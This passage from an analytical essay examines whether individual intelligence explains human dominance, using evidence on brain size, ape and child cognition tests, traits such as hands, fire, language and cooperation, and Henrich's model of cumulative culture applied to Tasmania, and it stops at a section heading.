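*Homo floresiensis*, which stood about a metre tall, is another exception. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that it made sophisticated tools and could perhaps navigate, although its brain was about as large as a chimpanzee's. A species could therefore make stone tools without a large brain. However, the estimate of its brain size comes from a single skull, and nobody knows how the brain was organised.

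Neanderthals had brains about as large as those of the *Homo sapiens* who outlived them, so brain volume does not explain which species survived. Neanderthals also never farmed, but this is weaker evidence because *Homo sapiens* did not farm either when Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago.

The oldest skulls that many researchers assign to *Homo sapiens*, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old. Tattersall and colleagues exclude them and start the species at about 230,000 years. On either date, technology changed slowly for more than 200,000 years, though people did make progress. Ben‐Dor and Barkai report that the greatest distance people moved stone rose from a local scale among the earliest toolmakers to several hundred kilometres by the coldest part of the last ice age. But farming began only about 12,000 years ago and industry less than 300 years ago, and brains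 did not grow at either point. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* uses the recent record to argue against the idea that larger brains bring better technology.

### The dispute over shrinking brains

Many anthropologists think that human brains have become smaller. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) plotted the volumes of 985 skulls from the past ten million years and looked for dates at which the trend changed. They found a sharp fall within the last 3,000 years, and their estimated slope implies a loss of about 11 percent. They suggested that people needed less brain tissue once societies stored knowledge outside individual brains and made decisions in groups, and they compared this with ants.

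In *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) objected to the sample. More than half of the skulls dated from the past 100 years, and only 23 came from the crucial period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. Complex societies arose at different times in different places, yet the analysis pooled skulls from around the world, including 165 from Australian hunter-gatherers. When they averaged brain size within each century for the *Homo sapiens* skulls, they found no significant change. They concluded that brain size has been stable for 300,000 years.

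Averaging by century has a drawback too, because a century with one skull counts as much as a century with hundreds. DeSilva's group raised this objection in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) and, after correcting its data, reported an average of 1,458 ml for 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls more than 11,700 years old, compared with 1,304 ml for recent people. The difference was still more than 100 ml when the group used a separate collection of 5,288 recent skulls, which averaged 1,349 ml.

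It therefore seems likely that brains shrank by 100 to 150 ml, but the evidence that this happened 3,000 years ago is weaker. The group checked that date by comparing skulls from before and after it, which would probably show a difference even if brains had shrunk 8,000 years ago.

Neither side finds that brains grew when people took up farming or industry, so the argument from intelligence does not depend on which side is right. There is some evidence that brains grew in the twentieth century. *Trends in Intracranial and Cerebral Volumes of Framingham Heart Study Participants* reports that, among people born between 1930 and 1970, those born in later decades had larger skull volumes, but industry was already well established by then.

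### Young children and apes on the same tests

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who were too young for school. The children should have led on every kind of task if humans have more general intelligence than apes, but mainly on social tasks if humans have instead evolved special skills for learning from other people.

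The ten tasks about the physical world included keeping track of a hidden reward and picking the larger of two quantities. The six social tasks included copying a demonstrated solution, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tests over several days. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
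|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical, overall** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social, overall** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding other minds | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have specialised social skills and not just more general intelligence. The individual tasks make the result less clear-cut. Children beat chimpanzees on all three causality tasks that required a judgement before acting. The causality averages are equal only because of one other task, a single trial in which 74 percent of the chimpanzees but 23 percent of the children used a stick to pull in a reward that was out of reach. Without that task, the children would lead by 80 percent to 63 percent. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctive human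 ability may be an understanding of hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

The size of the children's social lead over chimpanzees also depends heavily on social learning, which makes up a third of the social score but consists of only three trials. Without it, the lead falls from 38 percentage points to 20. Chimpanzees did as well as children at pointing to a cup that held a reward.

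The testing conditions may have favoured the children. Humans tested both groups, so only the children were tested by their own species. The children also had a parent in the room, while the apes lived in sanctuaries or a care centre. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks gave no sign that a human partner made a significant difference. They also report that the apes were bolder than the children, and that bolder apes did no better on the social tasks. Other experiments have since found more social understanding in chimpanzees. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes chimpanzees that looked towards the place where someone wrongly believed an object was, even though the chimpanzees knew it was no longer there.

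The chimpanzees had an age advantage, since they were ten years old on average and the children had been talking for only about a year. The two groups' equal scores on physical tasks therefore show roughly what humans can do early in development, not what they can do as adults. The children's lead on social tasks need not be entirely inborn, because they had already spent two and a half years learning from adults.

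Researchers have since given all or part of the battery to ten other primate species, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*. Bonobos performed similarly to the other apes. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) found that 18 macaques and baboons also performed largely like apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. These monkeys and ravens have much smaller brains than chimpanzees. Brain size may matter little for such tasks, or the tasks may be too coarse to detect what a larger brain adds. If the tasks are too coarse, the tie between children and chimpanzees on physical tasks does not show that humans and chimpanzees have equal general ability.

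### Adults and the chimpanzee memory dispute

Adult humans are far better than adult apes at language and mathematics, but they have also had years of teaching. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human thinking skills. To compare individual ability in adults, researchers need tasks on which culture gives little help, and short-term memory tasks seemed suitable.

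In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee, Ayumu, had beaten nine humans at a memory task. Five numerals appeared on a touchscreen for about a fifth of a second before white squares covered them. Ayumu recalled their positions and order with about 79 percent accuracy. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) pointed out that Ayumu had practised for many sessions, while the humans had not practised at all. They gave two people practice, and both matched Ayumu. In *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, Collins (2024) adds that another team trained two students to do better than Ayumu.

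*Symbolic representation of number in chimpanzees* (2009) reports that three young chimpanzees memorised numerals better than human adults, but that chimpanzees were worse at imitation and at matching information across the senses.

Estimates of chimpanzees' working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, vary. *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, by Read, Manrique and Walker, puts it at about two items, comparable to a child of four or five, according to Collins. The paper also questions whether the numeral task tests working memory. In a 2019 experiment, chimpanzees had to remember which boxes they had already searched. The best performers remembered at least four items and one young chimpanzee more than seven, according to The Conversation's *Chimpanzees working memory is remarkably similar to our own*. SEED Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory*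 compares their performance with that of seven-year-old children.

By both estimates, chimpanzees have roughly the working memory of a young child. This is a real disadvantage, but it looks small compared with the difference in dominance between chimpanzees and humans. Either other components account for much of human power, or a modest advantage in ability can have very large consequences.

### The case for individual ability

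The drawbacks of a large brain are good evidence that it was useful. Pinker, in *The cognitive niche* (2010), lists the energy brain tissue consumes, the changes to the female pelvis that allow the birth of large-headed babies, and the risk of injury from falls. Natural selection would not have favoured an organ with these drawbacks unless it brought a large benefit, and most of the growth in brain size came long before farms, writing or machines. But this argument does not establish which ability provided the benefit. Ben‐Dor and Barkai classify more than twenty hypotheses about human evolution, many of which explain it by social life or learning from others instead of individual reasoning.

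Brains may also have improved without growing. Tattersall and colleagues say that living apes cannot make even the first kinds of stone tools, yet the australopiths who made them had brains only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. They argue that a later reorganisation of the brain allowed *Homo sapiens* to think in symbols, which people began to do around 100,000 years ago, probably when they invented language. In their view, brains shrank because symbolic thought needed less brain tissue than older ways of thinking.

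A change in brain organisation could explain why Neanderthals, whose brains were equally large, did not achieve the same results. But soft tissue does not fossilise, so Tattersall and colleagues must infer this change from skeletons and behaviour. The dates are also a problem for their explanation of the shrinkage, because DeSilva's group found no trend in the size of *Homo sapiens* brains until after the end of the last ice age, almost 90,000 years after the proposed start of symbolic thought.

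Pinker explains more fully how thinking could have produced dominance. Most animals and plants defend themselves from being eaten with speed, armour or poison, and their enemies evolve ways around these defences over many generations. Humans can find a way around them within a lifetime by reasoning about cause and effect, then building a trap, removing a poison or coordinating a hunt. The species they eat can respond only by evolving, which is far slower. Pinker calls this way of life the "cognitive niche".

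One of his examples is a hunt by the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon. The hunters recognize an occupied armadillo burrow by the insects around its entrance, fill it with smoke and seal the other exits. Once, after they had dug several holes without success, a hunter pushed a knotted vine down the tunnel and twirled it. The others listened for the knot, marked the ground above it and dug straight down to the animal. The hunters had inherited part of this method and improvised the rest.

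Causal reasoning is central to Pinker's theory, but the theory does not imply that reasoning was enough on its own. He says that grasping hands and upright walking came before the expansion of the brain and may have made intelligence more useful, because an animal that could imagine a tool could also make and carry it. He also argues that know-how, language and cooperation each make the other two more valuable. Vinding's position is similar, but he uses it to question how much intelligence can do alone, while Pinker is explaining why intelligence evolved.

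Other researchers doubt that advanced reasoning came first. *The origins of human cumulative culture* proposes that people evolved their advanced cognitive abilities because they already depended on knowledge they passed to one another.

### What a constant factor can explain

Human power has grown enormously in the past 12,000 years, but the fossil record shows no growth in human brains over that time. Brain growth therefore can't be the driving cause of the increase, meaning the cause that determined when it happened and how fast it went. Human brains could still be an enabling cause, one that made the increase possible.

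The human brain may explain why humans eventually built factories and chimpanzees did not, but if it stayed the same, it cannot explain why industry began in the eighteenth century and not 50,000 years earlier. Similarly, a harbour built in 1800 may explain why a town became a port and its inland neighbour did not. If the harbour never changed, it cannot explain why the town's trade grew faster in the 1950s than in the 1850s.

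Ben‐Dor and Barkai draw a similar distinction for human evolution. A "threshold" cause starts a change but doesn't keep driving it, as when a species adapts after grassland replaces forest. A "gradient" cause keeps growing because each response makes the next problem larger. They class Pinker's theory of the cognitive niche mainly as an account of how human traits work, and secondarily as a threshold. That may understate the theory, because abilities that raise each other's value could also drive continuing change.

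The first premise of the argument from intelligence compares humans with other species, so the fact that human brain size has stayed constant does not refute it. The record does rule out the idea that human power simply rises with brain size. Defenders of the argument would also be wrong to assume that, because a certain level of ability made civilisation possible, more ability must bring proportionally more power.

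The past cannot show whether raising individual ability above the modern human level would increase human capability, because two simple models fit the same history. In the first, capability Y is individual ability A multiplied by the stock of knowledge and tools K, so Y = A × K. If A stays fixed while K grows a thousandfold, Y also grows a thousandfold. All of that growth comes from K, yet doubling A would have doubled Y at any date. In the second model, ability only has to pass a minimum, and capability then depends on K alone. Once people are above that minimum, this model predicts the same history, but doubling A would not change Y. To tell the two models apart, we would need a case in which individual ability rose well above the modern human level, and the fossil record contains none.

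## Testing which human traits are necessary: hands, speech, fire and cooperation

Brain size and individual ability leave much of human dominance unexplained, so other human traits need the same scrutiny. Vinding claims that losing hands, upright walking, vocal cords or a large brain would leave humanity almost completely incapable. A fuller list of such traits would include control of fire, large-scale cooperation and a long childhood.

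Vinding's claim could be about everyone losing the trait overnight in a society that relies on it, everyone losing it but having generations to adapt, or human ancestors never having had it. A town that loses its only bridge overnight is in trouble, but within ten years it can set up a ferry. If the bridge had never existed, the town might not exist either. Vinding's argument about how humans took over the world concerns ancestors who never had the trait, while his argument about keeping civilisation going concerns losing it today.

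### Hands and upright walking

Pinker thinks hands made intelligence more useful because they turn ideas into objects. Hands also make language more useful, because instructions for building a boat help only a listener who can build one. In UBC Psychology's *Whales and dolphins have rich ‘human-like’ cultures and societies*, Susanne Shultz, an evolutionary biologist at Manchester, says that whales and dolphins will never match human cities and technologies because they "didn't evolve opposable thumbs".

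Thumbs cannot fully explain human dominance, since chimpanzees have them too. Other body parts can do some of the work of hands. Elephants grip with their trunks and crows with their beaks, and some people born without arms write and drive with their feet. But those people use pens and cars that other people's hands helped to make. If everyone suddenly lost the use of their hands, farms, hospitals and repair crews would fail long before anyone could redesign their equipment.

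Upright walking frees the hands to carry tools, food and infants over long distances. Footprints at Laetoli in Tanzania show that human relatives walked upright about 3.7 million years ago, more than half a million years before the first widely accepted stone tools. Upright walking and grasping hands were therefore not enough to produce even simple stone tools quickly.

Today upright walking is much easier to replace than hands. People who use wheelchairs work as surgeons, engineers and farmers. If nobody could stand, people would have to rebuild houses, vehicles and workplaces, and many would suffer in the meantime, but they would still have hands to do the work. It is harder to say what would have happened if human ancestors had never walked upright. Chimpanzees sit down to crack nuts, so an animal can use tools without standing, but an animal that walks on all fours cannot easily carry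 a collection of them.

### Fire and cooking

The primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that cooking gave humans enough energy to support a large brain. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's resting energy. Heat softens food and breaks down starch and protein, so the body gets more energy from the same meal and uses less to chew and digest it. Chimpanzees chew for around six hours a day and humans for about one. On Wrangham's account, cooking began almost two million years ago, and early humans then evolved smaller teeth and guts and larger brains, and had more free time.

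Modern people who eat only raw food provide some support. A German survey of more than 500 people on raw diets, published in 1999, found that about 30 percent of the women under 45 had partly or completely stopped menstruating, a sign that the body lacks energy for pregnancy. Unlike early humans, these women could buy fruit and vegetables that farmers had bred to be easy to eat. However, they had chosen an unusual diet, and many were very thin, so we cannot use the survey to separate the effect of rawness from that of eating too little.

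The main difficulty with the cooking explanation is the dates. Brains first grew between 2.0 and 1.5 million years ago, but the earliest widely accepted traces of fire at a place where humans lived, in Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa, are about a million years old. Signs of regular fire use become common only about 400,000 years ago. Fire could easily have left no trace at older sites, but on the evidence so far, cooking fits the second period of brain growth, which began about 700,000 years ago, better than the first. Eating more meat, and using stone tools to slice it and pound roots, could have supplied the extra energy for the first period.

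Fire also made later technology possible. Potters need it to harden clay, and smiths need it to get metal from ore. Copper melts at 1,085°C, a temperature no animal can produce with its body. Modern people could cook and smelt with electricity from sunlight or nuclear power, but they would need metal and glass to build the equipment, and people first made those materials with fire. Fire is therefore easier to replace after a civilisation has used it than before. A species that lived entirely under water might never develop such technology, however intelligent it was.

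### Speech and language

Vinding's list includes vocal cords because speech lets people share plans and teach skills. It also works in the dark and leaves the hands free. But deaf communities have created complete languages without speech.

Before the 1970s, deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another. Most lived with hearing relatives and communicated through homesign, a set of gestures that a deaf child and the family work out for themselves. *Community interactions and phonemic inventories in emerging sign languages* reports that a school in the capital, Managua, opened in 1974 with 25 deaf pupils and had 100 by 1979. A vocational school for adolescents followed in 1980, and by 1983 the schools had more than 400 deaf students.

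*Birth of a Language in the Backlands of Brazil* (Almeida-Silva, Nitschke and colleagues, 2025) reports that the teachers concentrated on lip-reading in Spanish and did not teach a sign language, but let the children sign outside class. On the school bus and in the playground, the children settled on shared signs and consistent ways of using them. This became Nicaraguan Sign Language.

Senghas, Kita and Ozyurek (2004), in *Children creating core properties of language*, found that the children often split an event into separate signs. When Spanish speakers describe a cat rolling down a hill, they tend to show the rolling and the descent in a single gesture. Nicaraguan signers more often made one sign for rolling and another for going down. Splitting events this way makes a language more powerful, because signers can reuse each sign in other sentences. The children also arranged the signs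 according to rules that do not appear in the gestures of the hearing people around them.

Later pupils changed the language further. *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)* (Brentari, Goldin-Meadow and colleagues, 2024) describes how word order changed over the language's first two decades. To report that a man pushed a woman, early signers tended to sign "man push woman be-pushed", while later signers tended to sign "man woman push be-pushed". *Children Creating Language* (2001) compared two groups of learners and concluded that the more systematic grammar came from the youngest children, not adults.

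The Nicaraguan pupils were at school in a capital city, so an existing language could have influenced them. Várzea Queimada, a village in north-eastern Brazil, is a more isolated case. It has about 900 inhabitants, 34 of them deaf from birth. The first known deaf villager was born in 1932, and the deaf villagers first encountered Brazil's national sign language in 1998. By then they had a well-established language of their own, Cena. Almeida-Silva and colleagues report that signers use it to tell stories, pass on recipes, gossip and talk about politics. A dictionary records 247 of its signs, and many hearing villagers sign too.

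These cases show that language does not require vocal cords, but they leave open whether a civilisation could have arisen without speech, because speaking people ran the schools and most of the economy around the signers. The children also had modern human brains, which may have evolved partly through generations of speech. *Creating a communication system from scratch* reports an experiment in which gestures worked better than vocal sounds for inventing new labels, but its participants already spoke a language, so it leaves the same question open. Signing also needs light and a clear view, and it is harder to do while using tools.

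Language itself is much harder to replace. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* examined deaf Nicaraguan adults who had only ever used homesign. A lifetime of watching other people had not taught them that someone can hold a false belief, an understanding that is important for teaching, bargaining and detecting lies. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* reports that deaf children who were first exposed to language late were worse at tracking small numbers of objects. This was unexpected, because infants, monkeys and fish can do it, and earlier work had found the same ability in deaf adults without language. The evidence about numbers is therefore mixed. Vinding's argument would be stronger if he replaced "vocal cords" with "language".

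### Cooperation and a long childhood

Cooperation lets people specialise. A toolmaker who can trade for food has time to make better tools, and one person's invention can benefit thousands of others. Chimpanzees cooperate in groups of a few dozen, whereas people routinely depend on millions of strangers. But scale alone is not enough. A leafcutter ant colony can have millions of workers and grows its own fungus for food, but ants do not keep inventing new techniques.

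People have often replaced one basis for cooperation with another, such as kinship with contracts and courts, but nothing has replaced cooperation itself. If people suddenly refused to work with anyone outside their families, cities would run out of food within days. Small bands could not run a power grid, though they could still survive by foraging, as humans did for most of their history.

A long childhood gives people time to learn before they have to support themselves. Among the Aché, who lived by foraging in Paraguay, hunters get their best results long after they reach full strength, which suggests that hunting skill takes decades to acquire. Early learning is especially important for language. Almeida-Silva and colleagues describe a critical period, lasting until about puberty, in which children pick up a language without effort. The Nicaraguan evidence suggests that young children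 also help to improve the language they learn.

If children began to mature in three years, today's adults would keep their skills, so the damage to civilisation would appear over decades as those adults retired. Longer training in adulthood might make up for some of it, if children had learned a first language in time.

### How the answer changes with the kind of loss

The ratings below are judgements based on this evidence, not measurements. "Sudden loss" means that every human loses the trait today.

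| Trait | Sudden loss | Loss with generations to adapt | Never present in human evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping hands | Collapse | Partly replaceable by feet and redesigned machines | Advanced technology very unlikely |
| Upright walking | Serious disruption | Largely replaceable by wheels and seats | Uncertain |
| Vocal speech | Serious disruption, eased by writing and signing | Replaceable by sign language | Uncertain |
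| Control of fire | Collapse | Largely replaceable by electric heat | No known route to metals |
| Large-scale cooperation | Collapse into small groups | No known replacement | Advanced technology very unlikely |
| Long childhood | Slow decline | Partly replaceable by adult training | Advanced technology unlikely |

Vinding's claim holds best for the sudden loss of hands. It is too strong for upright walking and vocal speech, two of the four traits he names. A society that lost either would be much poorer for a time but far from "almost completely incapable".

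Time to adapt makes a large difference because a working society can use what it still has to replace what it has lost. People could teach one another to sign only because they still had hands, and they could build wheelchairs only because they still had factories. Signing, helped by writing, can replace speech, but a society that lost both hands and voice would have far fewer options than one would expect from the separate ratings.

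### Animals with some of the traits

No experiment can remove a trait from human evolution. Animals that have some of the traits and lack others are the nearest available evidence.

| Animal | Relevant traits it has | Main traits it lacks | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins and whales | Large brains, social learning, cooperation, complex calls, long youth | Hands, fire | Some bottlenose dolphins protect their snouts with sponges |
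| Octopuses | Eight dexterous arms, good problem-solving | Long life, parental teaching, close cooperation, fire | Some carry coconut shells as shelter |
| New Caledonian crows | Precise beak, good problem-solving, time with parents | Hands, large-scale cooperation, fire | They make hooked tools from twigs |
| Elephants | Dexterous trunk, large brain, family groups, long youth | Language, fire | They swat flies with branches |
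| Chimpanzees | Hands, social learning, group hunting, long youth | Habitual upright walking, language, fire | Some groups crack nuts with stones |

Whales and dolphins are the most informative case for social life. In *The social and cultural roots of whale and dolphin brains*, Fox, Muthukrishna and Shultz (2017) examined whether species with larger brains also have richer social lives. They sorted 90 species by group size, then searched published research for eight kinds of behaviour, including alliances, group hunting, care for others' young, social learning and complex calls. Each species received up to three points for each kind. Biologists have studied some species far more than others, so they adjusted the scores for the number of publications on each species.

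Their main analyses covered 46 species. The species with the largest brains live in mid-sized groups, rather than alone or in herds of dozens or hundreds. For a given body size, species with larger brains also had a wider range of social behaviour and a more varied diet. In a later essay in Inference, Fox concludes that the depth and variety of relationships matter more than the number of companions.

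The link with group type is less certain than the summary suggests. Adjusted for body size, the estimates of Fox and colleagues imply that species in mid-sized groups have brains about 35 percent larger than those of mostly solitary species, but the confidence interval runs from about 5 percent smaller to 90 percent larger. The evolutionary biologist Robert Barton also warned in Scientific American against inferring causes from these correlations. Social life may have favoured large brains, or large brains may have allowed a richer social life. Fox and colleagues think each encouraged the other.

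Whichever came first, the two together did not lead to technology. Humpback whales learn new feeding methods from one another, and neighbouring groups of killer whales keep different diets and calls for long periods. These animals support Vinding's view that a large brain, social learning and cooperation are not enough. They do not confirm Shultz's suggestion that what they lack is hands, because they also live in water, have no fire or known equivalent of human language and, on the better-supported counts, have fewer cortical neurons than humans. Elephants live on land and have a dexterous trunk, but they have no advanced technology either.

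Tool use requires neither hands nor a large brain, since ants, crabs, archerfish and cockatoos all use tools. Having hands or a large brain is also not enough. In Nautilus' *Tools of the Wild*, Haslam and Desmond note that most chimpanzees do not use stone tools, as far as anyone has observed, and that most dolphins, octopuses and crows seem to manage without tools of any kind. *Why Don't All Animals Use Tools?* (2026), by the same researchers, points out that biologists still cannot predict when, why or in which species tool use will appear.

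Tool use may be rare because tools are seldom worth the effort when an animal's own teeth, claws or beak already do the job. Other researchers reply that many animals would benefit from tools they never use. If nobody can explain why chimpanzees in one forest crack nuts with stones and those in another do not, it would be rash to claim that hands and intelligence together must lead to technology.

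Haslam and Desmond define tool use by what an animal does, whether or not it understands its actions. This is sensible for comparing species, but it means tool-using ants are weak evidence against the importance of intelligence. The ants' techniques vary little, whereas people keep combining old tools into new ones. Anyone who attributes human dominance to intelligence has to explain that accumulation, and the simple tool use seen in other animals is only a small part of it.

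### Necessary components need not matter equally

Even if every trait on the list were necessary, some could still matter far more than others. Suppose capability (Y) depends on the quality of hands (H) and thinking (T) as Y = H^0.1 × T^0.9. Both are necessary, because capability falls to zero if either does. Yet doubling the quality of thinking raises capability by 87 percent, compared with only 7 percent for hands. Swapping the exponents would swap these percentages, but the removal test would still show only that both traits are necessary. Vinding's list therefore cannot refute the view that hands are necessary but thinking made the difference.

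Chimpanzees have hands but lack language, fire and large-scale cooperation, so these three are better candidates than hands for explaining why humans dominate chimpanzees, although the more precise human grip might contribute. But defenders of the argument from intelligence can attribute all three to better thinking, as they do tools, and comparing the two species cannot rule that out.

All these conclusions rest on one technological species. Six traits that a species can either have or lack give 2^6 = 64 possible combinations, and only one is known to have produced an industrial civilisation, though others might have worked too. Humans also have features that presumably contributed nothing, such as a chin, which no other living ape has. A simple comparison of humans with other apes would count the chin as a possible cause of civilisation alongside language. We dismiss it only because nobody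 can describe how a chin would help, so the case for each trait depends heavily on a convincing mechanism.

Some steps in humans' rise to dominance happened more than once, although the whole rise happened only once. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, including the Middle East, China, Mexico and New Guinea, which suggests that it was not a lucky accident. But all of those farmers had hands, language, fire and modern human brains, so their success doesn't show which of these were necessary.

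## Measuring how much depends on knowledge passed between people

Language, cooperation and a long childhood all help people learn from one another. Someone who learns well starts with techniques that took earlier generations centuries to work out, and may improve one before passing it on. Researchers call the result cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and techniques that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. It is the obvious candidate to explain why human power kept growing after human brains stopped getting bigger.

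Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna describe people who learn from one another as a "collective brain". *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* compares inventors to neurons, since an innovation doesn't depend on a particular inventor, just as a thought doesn't depend on a particular neuron. In this view, progress depends on how many people are in contact, how accurately they copy one another and how much their ideas differ. If this is right, the argument from intelligence may attribute to individual minds what many minds achieved together.

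### Burke and Wills at Cooper Creek

In August 1860 Robert O'Hara Burke, a police officer, led an expedition out of Melbourne to cross Australia from south to north. His deputy, William John Wills, was a surveyor who had studied medicine. They and two other men got close to the north coast in February 1861. One man died on the way back, and the other three reached their depot at Cooper Creek on 21 April, hours after the party guarding it had given up and left.

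The Yandruwandha people, who lived along the creek, gave the men fish and cakes made from nardoo, a small fern whose spore cases can be ground into flour. The explorers later gathered and ground nardoo themselves and ate large amounts, but they kept getting weaker. Burke and Wills died around the end of June. The third man, John King, went to live with the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a search party arrived in September.

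Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. One explanation of the deaths is that the Yandruwandha made the enzyme mostly harmless by washing and heating the nardoo, and that the explorers skipped steps whose purpose they could not have guessed. Others put more weight on scurvy and hunger. Either way, capable adults starved in a place where other people raised families. *Cultural Evolution* (2015) mentions European explorers who died in similar circumstances in the Arctic, in tropical forests and along the coasts of North America.

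The comparison is useful because the explorers and the Yandruwandha had the same kind of brain but different knowledge. It is imperfect because the explorers were exhausted, there were only three of them, and Burke had put off some of the people who could have helped by firing a shot over their heads. King survived because other people were generous, not because he had mastered their techniques. The case shows that human intelligence without local knowledge can fail even at finding food. We can't tell from it how much intelligence contributed to the Yandruwandha's knowledge, though a chimpanzee in the same camp would presumably never have learned to make the cakes.

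### Henrich's model

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) models how the number of learners affects a skill. In the model, the skill can improve even though most learners end up worse than the person they copy.

1. Each of N people has some level of a skill, such as making fishing nets.
2. Everyone in the next generation tries to copy the most skilled person.
3. Most copies are worse than the original. The most common result falls short of the expert's level by an amount α, and β measures how widely the results spread.
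4. Through luck or experiment, a few learners may do better than the expert. The best learner becomes the expert whom the following generation copies.

Henrich assumes the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail towards high skill. Its average is 0.577β above its most common value, and the best of N people is on average about β × ln N above the group average, where ln is the natural logarithm.

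The change from one generation to the next therefore has two parts. Copying the best person instead of an average one gives learners a starting point that is β ln N higher. Imperfect copying then costs them α − 0.577β on average. The change in average skill is the gain minus the loss:

Δz̄ = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill stays level when this equals zero, which happens when ln N = α/β − 0.577. The critical number of learners is therefore:

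N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

If α/β is 7, the critical number is e^6.423, or about 616 learners. With 1,000 learners, average skill would rise by 0.49β per generation, while with 300 it would fall by 0.72β. Skills that are harder to copy have a higher α/β and take many more learners to maintain.

| α/β | Learners needed to keep the skill |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

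A large β helps because when learners make very different mistakes, one of those mistakes is more likely to be an improvement.

### Did Tasmania lose its techniques?

Henrich designed the model to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tools. People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about two dozen kinds of tools. Aboriginal people on the mainland, 200 km away, had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and barbed fishing spears.

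Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians. He leaves out children and halves the number of adults because men and women practised different crafts, which gives about 1,000 learners for each skill, or 800 without older people. A population can keep only skills with an α/β below about 7.5 if it has 1,000 learners, or below 8.9 if it has 4,000. If isolation reduced the number of learners from 4,000 to 1,000, as in Henrich's illustration, skills between those limits would have gone from improving slowly to declining.

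Bone tools are the clearest case. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and none from the past 3,500 years. Stone tools became somewhat finer over the same period. This is consistent with the model, in which an easy skill can keep improving in a population too small to retain a hard one.

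Climate is unlikely to explain why the Tasmanians' toolkit was so simple. The people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in a similar but colder environment, yet they sewed bark canoes and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. They outnumbered the Tasmanians at least two to one and stayed in contact with groups further north.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues object in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have given up. Boomerangs and many of the other missing tools may never have reached the island. Bone points were easy to make, since the main steps were to break a long bone and rub the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making baskets and bark canoes, which are harder to make. The model implies that the hardest skills should be lost first,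 so the loss of an easy one counts against it.

Henrich suspects that Tasmanians used the bone tools to make warm clothing, in which case they lost a more demanding craft when they lost the tools. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply to the critics by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, adds that tools often depend on several skills at once. A community that forgets how to make bowstrings, for example, has no use for its knowledge of arrows. But the reply leaves Tasmania for a separate paper and states that little in the theory depends on it. This retreat is sensible, because one well-documented loss of a simple tool is weak evidence for a theory about complex ones.

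The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland provide better evidence that communities can lose useful techniques. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older members, and the survivors no longer knew how to build kayaks or make bows. Migrants from Baffin Island taught them both techniques again in the 1860s. However, the Polar Inuit kept making other complex equipment throughout, even though they numbered only a few hundred. Either those skills were easier to copy than they look, or people worked harder to preserve them than the model assumes.

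### Do people really copy the best?

The model also depends on whom people copy. Vaesen and colleagues cite studies finding that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where everyone copies only a parent, or only the most common behaviour, a population's size is not linked to its skill.

Henrich and colleagues answer that people first learn from their parents and then look for someone better to learn from. Among the Aka, foragers in Central Africa, people reported learning most skills from a parent, but young men learned to hunt elephants from great hunters. In his 2004 paper, Henrich had already worked out what happens if learners copy the best person only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise. This multiplies the whole right-hand side of his equation by p, so skill changes more slowly but the critical population stays the same.

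That result holds only if children match their parents on average, with no loss in copying. Suppose instead that children lose as much skill in copying their parents as other learners lose in copying an expert. The learners who copy the expert can still raise the top level of skill, but there are only pN of them, so the population may have to be as large as N*/p. If one learner in five copies the expert, the critical population size for α/β = 7 could rise from 616 to about 3,080. The objection therefore weakens the effect but does not remove it, as long as some people seek out experts.

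Nobody can measure α and β in a prehistoric population, but Henrich and colleagues report one attempt to estimate them among living people, using women in Tonga who were trying to relearn a weaving technique. The technique had disappeared after European contact and survived only in a museum specimen. The estimates suggested that such a skill could easily decline if the teachers were not good enough.

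### Toolkits on islands and continents

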